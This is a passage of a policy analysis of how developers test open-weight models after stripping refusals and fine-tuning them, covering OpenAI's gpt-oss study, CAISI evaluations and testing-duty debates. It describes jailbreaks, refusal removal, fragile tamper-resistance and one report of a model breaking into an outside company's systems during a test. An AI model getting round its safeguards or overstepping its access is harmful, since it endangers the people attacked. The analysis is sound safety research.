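The team then made two kinds of modified gpt-oss-120b. The first kind refused almost no unsafe requests but kept its general abilities. The second kind also had extra training in biology or hacking. The team mainly used reinforcement learning, with the same software that OpenAI uses to train its reasoning models. It did not publish the modified weights.

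OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, tracks three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. The team left out self-improvement because gpt-oss was far from dangerous in that area and a modest amount of fine-tuning seemed unlikely to change this. The policy rates a model "High" if it could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. In biology, that means giving novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat.

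### Biology

OpenAI let the biology version browse the web during training and testing because it had found earlier that browsing raises biology scores considerably. The training data included public and private biology questions, as well as laboratory procedures into which o3 had inserted mistakes for the model to find. The team compared the biology version with a version of o3 that does not refuse requests and with three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

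| Test | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the other open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers on creating a biological threat | 20% | Worse | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical knowledge that is hard to look up | 80% | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
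| Troubleshooting unpublished laboratory procedures | 80th percentile of 12 experts | Worse | Significantly better than all three |

The released gpt-oss scored zero on the written answers because it refused to give them. The fine-tuned version scored above the experts, so testing only the released model would have badly understated what a downloader could get from it. But the model did not reach the expert level at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even with training aimed at that task.

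Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and connecting a browser. The specialist training seems to have added less. This affects the cost of testing, because a developer can take the first two steps without collecting expert biology data.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the strongest modified versions scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. Asking the model each question several times and taking the most common answer did not raise its scores.

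### Hacking

For hacking, the team trained the model on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, exercises in which a player breaks into a prepared program or system to find a hidden piece of text. The model had a web browser and a terminal with common security tools, but the team blocked websites that contained solutions. The team kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

The extra training helped very little. The score on the professional challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored at or below o3's level. The team also tested the models on five simulated networks that required a series of steps. Every model, including o3, scored zero unless it received hints.

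Removing refusals could not help, because the original gpt-oss never refused these tasks. The browser rarely helped. The model did not try to use it in 74% of cases and found helpful information in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses in working as an agent, such as misjudging how long a command could run or abandoning a promising approach too soon.

The researchers tried other ways to raise the score, such as training on another model's successful solutions and letting gpt-oss choose among several next steps. None added more than four percentage points. Repeated attempts could help more, but the researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional challenges. An attacker searching open-source code on a private computer might be able to make that many attempts, but hundreds of failures on a live network would probably attract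 attention.

### The comparisons behind the release decision

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what open models already offered, without substantially advancing the frontier. They say this finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The comparison with other open models probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added. The team fine-tuned gpt-oss but lacked the capacity to fine-tune every model, so it left DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen unmodified, although an attacker could modify those too. The team partly allowed for this by testing Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product apparently built on DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

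The comparison with o3 was more favourable to release. For biology, the researchers used a non-public version of o3 without refusals as an upper limit on the help an attacker could get by tricking the public version or splitting a harmful request into innocent parts. If attackers can get only part of that help from the public version, gpt-oss adds more to what they can do than the comparison suggests.

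OpenAI also used o3 to judge absolute risk, because it had rated o3 below High. But its closed models had advanced since then. On July 17, 2025, less than three weeks before the release, OpenAI published the safety report for ChatGPT Agent, which it treated as High in biology. A model roughly level with o3 could therefore have been close to the High threshold. OpenAI has not published the scores that would make a model High, so outsiders cannot tell how close it was.

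To avoid the ratchet problem, the researchers recommended that developers consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

### The outside review

OpenAI asked METR, a research organization that tests AI models, and other outside experts to review its methods. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, but METR's table adds up to eight.

During the review, METR asked OpenAI to train the model on material more like the test of errors in laboratory procedures, and OpenAI added procedures with deliberate mistakes to the training data. OpenAI also corrected an earlier version of that test, which had overstated how well models performed. METR considered this test especially important because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline.

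METR was less satisfied with how OpenAI decides that a model is High. It asked for clear criteria, and OpenAI replied that it decides through a "holistic process". OpenAI later said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not give METR the numbers or the reasoning behind them. METR counted its recommendation as only partly addressed.

The review was also narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out in 14 business days with data it could obtain. It did not ask METR to judge whether it should publish the weights, or to consider attackers with more resources than the team had assumed. For instance, a biology start-up might retrain the model heavily for legitimate work and publish the result, which others could then misuse. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. At OpenAI's request, METR removed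 a reference to differences between the draft and the published study, but says it did not change its conclusions.

The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe* criticizes OpenAI for relying on a shifting standard and its internal framework, without external oversight. METR's review partly addresses this criticism, since outsiders checked and improved the methods. But they had no say over the release, and a standard based on the best models available at the time, here August 2025, does shift as new models come out.

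### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI began publishing evaluations of Chinese open-weight models in September 2025. In the first, it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, including gpt-oss, on 19 benchmarks. It evaluated Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking two months later and published the results in December. Three more models followed in 2026.

| Model | Results published | How CAISI tested it | Agent tools | Fine-tuned or refusals removed |
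|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Models as released | Yes | None described |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Model as released | Yes | None described |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | On CAISI's own cloud servers, with the developer's settings | Yes | None described |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Same, in a quantized version | Yes | No |
| Kimi K3, with AISI | July 2026 | Hosted model, before Moonshot published the weights | Yes | None described |

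Agent tools therefore appear in all five evaluations. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on the software and hacking tasks using a standard agent program and a fixed limit on how much text the model could process. The results show what a downloader could do with ordinary tools, but a downloader could also build a better agent program or give the model more time.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) addresses modification most clearly. CAISI tested the model only with its trained refusals in place. It describes its findings on safeguards as a lower bound on misuse because it measured only what people could obtain by prompting the model.

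The missing test leaves different questions open for hacking and biology. GLM-5.2 never refused on ten tasks that involved building an attack from a known software flaw, so removing its refusals would probably have made little difference there. The main unanswered question is how much specialist training would add to its hacking ability. In biology, GLM-5.2 refused some sensitive questions, though fewer than the American models did. CAISI measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. The results therefore do not show how useful a version without refusals would be to someone trying to cause harm.

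CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai when testing GLM-5.2 on mathematics, and the scores were 5–10% lower without it. CAISI also reproduced some of Z.ai's own results to check that quantization had not noticeably harmed performance.

The DeepSeek evaluation shows the limits of testing refusals alone. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. That difference is important to a business that wants a chatbot customers cannot easily abuse, but it matters much less for an attacker who downloads a model and retrains it.

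Only the Kimi K3 testers published results before the model's weights were due. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on July 23, four days before the planned release. The model's hosting arrangement limited the testers to a few cyber evaluations, including a benchmark of 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser.

| Cyber test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
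|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in the 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Browser flaws turned into full control of the program | Not stated | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |

Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. An attacker who can try again may care more about that one success than about the average. The testers concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The simulation had no active defenders, and its designers included a path for the attacker to find. The testers do not mention fine-tuning the model, and the weights were not yet public.

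### What other developers have published

Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. Their survey mostly covers models from 2025. According to the Centre for Future Generations, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable evaluations.

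A later review, *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern. It proposed four practices for evaluating open-weight models and checked 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none. This is strong evidence that developers rarely adapt their evaluations to open weights, although a family could miss one of the practices even if its developer tested modified versions.

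The review ended too early to cover GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, Meta's Muse Glimmer or Mistral Large 4, so its count does not show whether their developers tested modified versions. For GLM-5.2, CAISI found that Z.ai had reported no results on hacking, agent security or safeguards. DeepSeek published scores for V4, but the ones CAISI compared with its own came from ordinary capability benchmarks.

Z.ai addressed the problem in a framework it published with Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, in November 2026, five months after GLM-5.2 came out. In it, Tse and colleagues argue that developers should set stricter capability limits for open-weight models than for hosted ones. Z.ai's next large release will give a better idea of whether the framework has changed the company's testing.

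### Filtering the training data

NIST's draft suggests filtering dangerous material out of a model's training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) is the best-known test of this for open-weight models.

Casper and colleagues report that the filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of biological threats and that the models resisted thousands of steps of fine-tuning. Several researchers, including Casper and O'Brien, worked on both papers, so this is not an independent assessment. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents.

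Thousands of steps of fine-tuning may still be a small obstacle, since Casper and colleagues estimate that they may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They consider it unclear how much the need for suitable training material would hinder an attacker. A state weapons laboratory would presumably already have such material, while a lone novice might struggle to find it or recognize what it lacked.

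Without any further training, a filtered model could also answer questions about biological threats when the researchers put a text containing the answer into the prompt, such as a passage from a textbook or scientific paper. A downloader could supply such texts through a search tool, so filtering protects best where the information is hard to find. Filtering could also help if a model without background knowledge is bad at choosing what to search for, as human novices often are, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

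OpenAI's results were less encouraging. For gpt-oss, it had reused filters from GPT-4o to remove hazardous biological material from the training data, and had roughly halved the data from several biology sources. To test the effect, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in the same way. After both models had the same training to stop refusing requests, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict.

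This is weak evidence against thorough filtering, because a model can still learn a subject from half the usual material. The researchers also suggested that if removing the data made little difference, attackers might gain little by adding it back. They did not test this, and they listed further training on the removed documents as one way an attacker might do better than they had.

How well filtering works also depends on what developers want to remove. Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that filtering can produce a lasting safeguard when it removes material on a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it removes a very narrow scientific topic, examples of rude language, or examples of compliance with harmful requests. Hacking is a difficult case because the same knowledge helps both attackers and defenders. Mistakes are also expensive because a developer may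 not discover that a filter failed until after a long training run.

### Training a model to resist changes

Researchers who propose ways to make a finished model harder to retrain often report that the model withstands fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues say that such models withstand at most several hundred steps of fine-tuning when other teams attack them. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

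Safeguards fail partly because defenders usually prepare for a narrow set of attacks. A safeguard that survives one kind of fine-tuning may fail when an attacker changes the training data or the size of each update. Merging, quantization and pruning (deleting some of a model's weights) can also weaken safeguards, and researchers have not tested whether methods for resisting retraining withstand determined attackers who use these techniques. So a developer that reports resistance to fine-tuning has tested only some of the changes a downloader can make.

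O'Brien and colleagues also tested methods for making a trained model forget dangerous material. Some stopped the model from using biological information placed in the prompt, which filtering could not do. But fine-tuning could undo that protection.

Few developers seem to have used safeguards that resist tampering in 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning* (2025) lists Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 3 27B and Grok-1 as having none.

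Other researchers have looked for ways to offer partial access before a full release. A developer could give users most of a model and keep the remaining layers on its own servers. The developer could then observe how people use the model, but attackers can often reconstruct a small missing part, and the constant exchange of data slows the model down. A developer could also encrypt the weights so that users can run the model without reading them. This currently works only for models with tens of millions of parameters, and gpt-oss-120b is more than a thousand times larger.

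### Cost and later techniques

OpenAI showed that a large developer can test strongly modified versions of a model before releasing it. It already had the training software, the model and much of the data, and it could act on several outside suggestions within weeks. A smaller developer or a public agency would have to buy or build more of these resources.

The full test was also expensive to repeat for every rival model, which limited what OpenAI could compare. A budget of $1 million, the bottom of the range the researchers assumed for an attacker, would buy 100,000 chip-hours at $10 an hour, or about 5% of the computing used to train gpt-oss-120b. At $2.50 an hour, it would buy about 19%.

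A developer can remove a model's refusals with far less training than OpenAI used for its specialist versions, and then connect the model to ordinary tools. Those two changes produced most of gpt-oss's improvement in biology. Both they and OpenAI's more extensive training produced almost no improvement in hacking.

The hacking result is probably the more likely of the two to become outdated. Wallace and colleagues used simple agent programs and acknowledged that more elaborate ones, which track progress and divide work among several copies of a model, had helped in other studies. Their training data also contained no real, previously unknown software flaws. Many of the failures came from poor time management and tool use, which a better agent program might correct without changing the weights.

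AISI had a similar problem testing newer models. Its simulated attacks cannot show whether a model fails because it lacks hacking skill or loses track of a long plan, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* (2026). This makes it harder to predict what modification could add, since a model that lacks skill may need specialist training, while one that loses track of its plan may only need better software around it.

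Newer open-weight models also change the worst case. In August 2025, no model in OpenAI's gpt-oss study, including o3, could complete any of the five simulated networks without hints. In July 2026, Kimi K3 completed a different simulated attack on its own in one of ten attempts. The two tests are not directly comparable, but an attacker today would probably start with a model like Kimi K3. The gpt-oss study cannot show how much fine-tuning would add to such a model.

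## Should developers have to test versions that others might build?

Developers of highly capable open models should probably have to test a version with refusals removed and ordinary tools added, but it is much less clear that they should have to predict what strangers could add through specialist training. Many of the arguments come from letters that companies, think tanks and academics sent to NIST about AI 800-1, in September 2024 on the first draft and in March 2025 on the second. NIST's guidance was voluntary, but some of the writers worried that it could become mandatory. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) pointed out that Colorado had already written NIST guidance into law, and warned that other governments might require practices that are very hard to carry out.

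Even critics of the draft accepted some testing. The AI Alliance, for example, asked NIST to recommend that developers red-team open models before release. The main dispute is over how far any duty to test should extend.

### The case for testing modified versions

When developers test only the released model, they are partly measuring safeguards that anyone who downloads it can remove. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, says in its 2026 statement *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that refusals cannot count as a durable safeguard once the weights are public. UK AISI likewise notes that testers who can only send prompts and read replies cannot assess the risks of modification.

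In a joint letter, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties group, and the research institute Data & Society (2024) wrote that tests of an original model often fail to predict the risks of products built on it, partly because firms accidentally weaken its safeguards when they adapt it. Even without changes to the weights, asking a model to reason step by step or showing it a few worked examples can make its safeguards less effective.

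A missed problem is more serious when a release cannot be undone. In a letter to NIST, Schuett, Williams and colleagues (2024) recommended more extensive risk assessment before anyone publishes the weights of a highly capable model, and advised developers not to publish any model more capable than all existing ones. They work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit, but wrote in their own names.

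The developer is also the only party that can arrange the test before release, because it controls the weights until then and outsiders cannot fine-tune the model without its permission. Someone who later removes the model's refusals in order to commit a crime will not assess the risk first.

Before releasing its open models Inkling and Inkling-Small, Thinking Machines trained versions of them to comply with harmful requests and ran those versions on tests of hacking and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The modified versions gave no help beyond what existing open models offered. Four outside organizations also tested Inkling before release. The company describes removing refusals but does not describe specialist training in biology or hacking, so its test seems narrower than OpenAI's test of gpt-oss. Still, it shows that OpenAI is not the only developer able to test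 modified versions, although Thinking Machines already had much of the equipment because it runs a fine-tuning service, Tinker.

### The case against

No developer can test every version that others might build. The AI Alliance argued that developers cannot foresee every use or control how people modify their work. Summarizing a restaurant's lunch menu and summarizing threats from a terrorist group are the same technical task, but mistakes in the second are far more serious. The firm that chooses the use knows how serious mistakes would be, but the original developer may never learn of that use.

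Others might also add tools to a model. Researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) wanted developers to assess models as parts of agents that carry out attacks. But they also noted that better task-specific software, or more computing power per attempt, might improve an attack as much as a new generation of model would (Princeton CITP, 2024). A developer's results can therefore go out of date even if its model doesn't change.

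The methods were also immature. SIIA said work on measuring and reducing misuse risk was in its infancy, and wanted NIST to label a practice "aspirational" if no technical guidance existed for it. The AI Alliance complained that NIST assumed the existence of safety protocols that nobody had developed, and asked it to recommend research instead. Both objections are weaker now that OpenAI and Thinking Machines have described tests of modified versions, but their methods are not a standard.

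Cost is a more lasting objection. Schuett and colleagues estimated in a letter to NIST that developers had already released at least 180 models that met the executive order's size requirement, although few if any of them posed serious risks. If each developer had spent $1 million on fine-tuning, the low end of what OpenAI assumed an attacker could spend, the total would have been $180 million, mostly spent on harmless models. A university might have to give up publishing its model. The AI Alliance warned that smaller companies already struggle to afford compliance when different authorities set inconsistent rules.

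In *Comment on NIST/AISI AI 800-1*, Ball (2024) questioned whether the danger was real. He wrote that powerful open models had been available for as long as the US AI Safety Institute had existed, and that nobody could point to a major security incident that would not have happened without them. That was a fair point in September 2024, but open models have since become much better at hacking, so their earlier record is weak evidence about the risk today.

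### Stopping harm where it happens

Opponents of a broad testing duty can also argue that the money would do more good elsewhere. Princeton CITP recommended stronger defences at the "attack surface", the place where an attacker would use what the model produces. For disinformation this is usually a social media platform, and for software flaws it is the vulnerable code. It also suggested early access for people who maintain critical software, as NIST later did in its second draft.

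These defences have a big advantage over release-time testing because they work whichever model an attacker uses and however someone has modified it. Restrictions on the sale of dangerous materials, which NTIA's report listed as a possible government response, have the same advantage. If a supplier refuses to sell a pathogen, it doesn't matter whether the customer got the instructions from a fine-tuned model or a textbook.

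Better defences reduce how much depends on testing, but they do not replace it, because defenders need to know what to prepare for. A bank that knows only the released model's modest hacking score may put off repairs that it would make at once if it knew how the model scored with its refusals removed and a debugger available. Defences also do little against some harms. A person can make sexual images of a classmate on a laptop, and a platform can act only once someone shares them.

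### Can a few tests stand for many modifications?

The answer depends on the kind of modification. Hugging Face carries thousands of "uncensored" versions of advanced open models, including hundreds based on gpt-oss, according to the Centre for Future Generations. Their makers used different data and methods but all tried to remove the same refusals. A developer can therefore learn a lot about most of these versions by thoroughly testing one that no longer refuses.

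Common tools are also fairly predictable. CDT and Data & Society suggested that red teams use any tools the developer plans to supply and the kind of agent software it expects people to use widely. This limited list will miss unusual tools, but it will cover what most downloaders try first.

Specialist training is much harder to represent with a few tests. A model trained on one laboratory's unpublished virus data may gain an ability that training on public biology questions would never reveal, and testing with either dataset would reveal little about hacking. The AI Alliance's point about unforeseeable changes is most convincing here.

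Developers could check their tests by comparing their own test versions with the versions others later build. Suppose Tidewater, the invented company from the earlier examples, publishes a model after its strongest test version solves 18 of 40 hacking tasks. A year later, Tidewater runs the best version that others have published on the same tasks. A score of 19 would suggest that a few tests had been enough, while a score of 33 would show that they had missed something important. If several developers published such comparisons, this dispute would involve less guesswork.

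### Who should pay?

Industry groups wanted NIST to divide the work between original developers and others. The AI Alliance asked it either to cover everyone who adapts or uses a model or to expect less of the original developer, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked it to clarify who is responsible for what when somebody fine-tunes a model. The Institute for Security and Technology (2025), a think tank, said AI agents will make liability harder to assign, because the link between a deployer's intent and the outcome weakens as agents respond to one another.

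Sharing the work of testing with the original developer makes sense for ordinary businesses. A hospital software firm that trains an open model on medical notes knows its own data and can test what that data added. The original developer can help by explaining how easily the model's safeguards break and by supplying test tools, as CDT and Data & Society recommended. They praised Meta and Google for publishing such material with their open models.

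Deliberate misuse is different, because the person who modifies the model wants it to be dangerous. Unless the government pays for testing, the cost must fall on the original developer or the eventual victims. It seems fairer for the developer to pay, at least for testing versions with refusals removed and common tools added, because it decides whether to publish the model.

Testing costs are still a problem for small developers. In a letter to NIST, Schuett and colleagues proposed lighter practices for models trained with less than 10²⁶ operations, though they called training compute a good but imperfect sign of capability. That threshold is too generous for open models, because even gpt-oss falls well below it. A cheap first test of capability would be a better way to decide which developers need to run the expensive tests. Princeton CITP also wanted developers to release their test environments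 for agents. A university could then use a large company's environment instead of paying to develop its own.

### Allowing for tools that do not exist yet

NIST uses a margin of safety to account for future tools. Stanford HAI (2024), an AI institute at Stanford University, gave a good reason for this margin when it told NIST to treat a test score as a lower bound on what a model can do. It cited a study in which the format of the prompt alone changed a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. That is an extreme case, and testers who try many formats will avoid most of the error, but they can't test methods that haven't been invented yet.

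A margin works if past improvements are a good guide to future ones. Suppose a developer finds that later tools and fine-tuning let five older models solve 1, 2, 2, 3 and 12 more tasks. A margin equal to the average gain, 4, would have been enough for four of the models but far too small for the last. A margin of 12 would have covered all five, but it might also have kept four fairly safe models off the market. The developer has to decide which mistake is worse, and it can't determine that from its data.

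Schuett and colleagues thought risk estimates were still too unreliable to decide a release by themselves, and preferred limits on what a model can do. A margin measured in solved tasks fits that approach better than one measured in expected deaths or dollars. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) recommended that companies decide what risk is unacceptable before they measure it. Companies should also set the margin before testing, because one that has already seen a score of 21 against a limit of 25 can easily persuade itself that a margin of 3 is enough.

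### Should a bad result delay release?

NIST's first draft advised developers to modify, delay or cancel a release if they could not manage the risk. In *Comments of TechFreedom*, Jung (2024) objected that this advice ignored the benefits of openness and the marginal-risk approach that NTIA had just adopted, and he wanted separate guidance for open models. Princeton CITP argued more narrowly that if a model adds little to the risk from existing ones, developers should consider alternatives to delay, such as helping likely targets defend themselves.

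The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, would hold back more models. Its *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) called for preventing the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available at all.

The enacted state laws mostly rely on disclosure, which is a poor response to a clearly dangerous result. If Tidewater published its weights with a report that a day of fine-tuning makes the model expert at hacking, attackers and defenders would learn this at the same time. Attackers could act immediately, while many defenders would need months to update their systems. Disclosure could also discourage honest testing. SIIA feared that companies would hesitate to release models if their reports exposed them to lawsuits, and that detailed reports could guide criminals.

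Delaying a release also does harm, especially to researchers and small firms that need the model. But unlike a release, a delay can be reversed when better evidence or defences arrive. Delay is therefore the better default when a modified version shows a large and dangerous gain over what people already have. It achieves much less if a rival has already published an equally capable model, although the ratchet objection is a reason not to use that excuse every time.

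### Staged release

Thinking Machines proposes a more gradual version of the staged release that NIST suggested. Hosted access would start with a small group and widen to the public under monitoring. Vetted defenders could then fine-tune the model on the company's servers before the company published the weights, which it would do only if the evidence supported it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight policy, also proposes tiers of openness that depend on rigorous risk assessment.

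The main objection is that there are no agreed criteria for when a model should move to the next stage. Thinking Machines acknowledges that it has not settled what evidence would justify the move or how to measure whether society is ready. Without criteria, a company could keep a model at the hosted stage indefinitely because hosting makes money, or rush through the stages because a competitor has released something. Thinking Machines has a commercial interest in hosted fine-tuning. Vetted customers are also unlikely to behave like attackers, so a trial period without incidents may reveal little about misuse.

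### A fixed budget for fine-tuning

A regulator could set the amount of effort developers must put into testing, instead of listing the modifications they must test. Every developer would use that effort to try to make its model as dangerous as possible, then report the result. Outsiders could compare models more easily, and developers would know when they had done enough.

The difficulty is choosing the amount. Compare a university that spends $200,000 on training with Tidewater, which spent $150 million on its largest model.

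| Rule | University's test budget | Tidewater's test budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of training cost | $2,000 | $1.5 million |
| Flat $1 million | $1 million, five times its training cost | $1 million, under 1% of its training cost |

Both developers can afford the percentage, but an attacker with $1 million could spend 500 times as much on the university's model as the university did. The flat amount is closer to what the attacker could spend, but it would probably stop the university from publishing its model. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring the full budget only from developers whose models do well on a cheap test when they don't refuse to answer.

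Any fixed budget also becomes a less demanding test as computing gets cheaper and methods improve, because attackers can do more with the same money. A developer could also comply while wasting the budget on poor training data. The rule would need regular updates and some check on quality.

### Retesting when tools improve

Stanford HAI wanted developers to keep reassessing risks after release and to follow research on how people could improve their models. Retesting avoids much of the guesswork in setting a margin, because testers can use new tools once they exist. It need not take much work, since a developer that keeps its tasks and its strongest test version can connect that version to a new agent program and rerun the tasks. The developer should also test the best version that others have published.

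Reports of misuse could show when a model needs retesting. In its *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Center for Data Innovation asked for a way to report such incidents after deployment.

The results of retesting come too late to stop the release. The developer can only warn defenders, ask platforms to remove the most dangerous versions and be more careful with its next model. Retesting is therefore a useful addition to testing before release, but a poor replacement for it. If a start-up closes a year after publishing its weights, someone else also has to take over the tests.

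### Testing by government

Government testers could cover some of the testing costs for small developers and use classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks. They would also reduce a conflict of interest. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at West Point, criticizes developers for measuring safety privately against standards they set themselves. CDT asked NIST to encourage developers to let independent evaluators test models before deployment. These evaluators could be private or public organizations.

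Testers of an open model would need its weights, or a way to fine-tune it, before release. Otherwise they could test only the hosted version, as AISI and CAISI did with Kimi K3.

The federal review framework of 2026 reportedly excludes open models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that this makes no sense. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 broke into an outside company's systems during a test, and Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, which would then escape the review. MacCarthy rejects the objection that reviewing open models is pointless because users can remove the guardrails, arguing that people can strip safeguards from closed models too. A better answer is that reviewers can remove the guardrails themselves and test the model without them.

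The biggest objection is that a voluntary test changes little if the developer can ignore the result. MacCarthy accepts this and wants a ban on models that fail. He argues that the government could enforce the ban through hosting platforms such as Hugging Face and through American cloud companies. That would keep a banned model away from most businesses, but a determined attacker could still get a copy through file sharing and run it privately. A ban would also give officials power over what researchers may publish, and MacCarthy concedes that some people doubt whether the Trump administration would use it impartially. For foreign models, he proposes that the United States make access to its market depend on safety testing and seek an agreement with China, whose companies publish many of the strongest open models.
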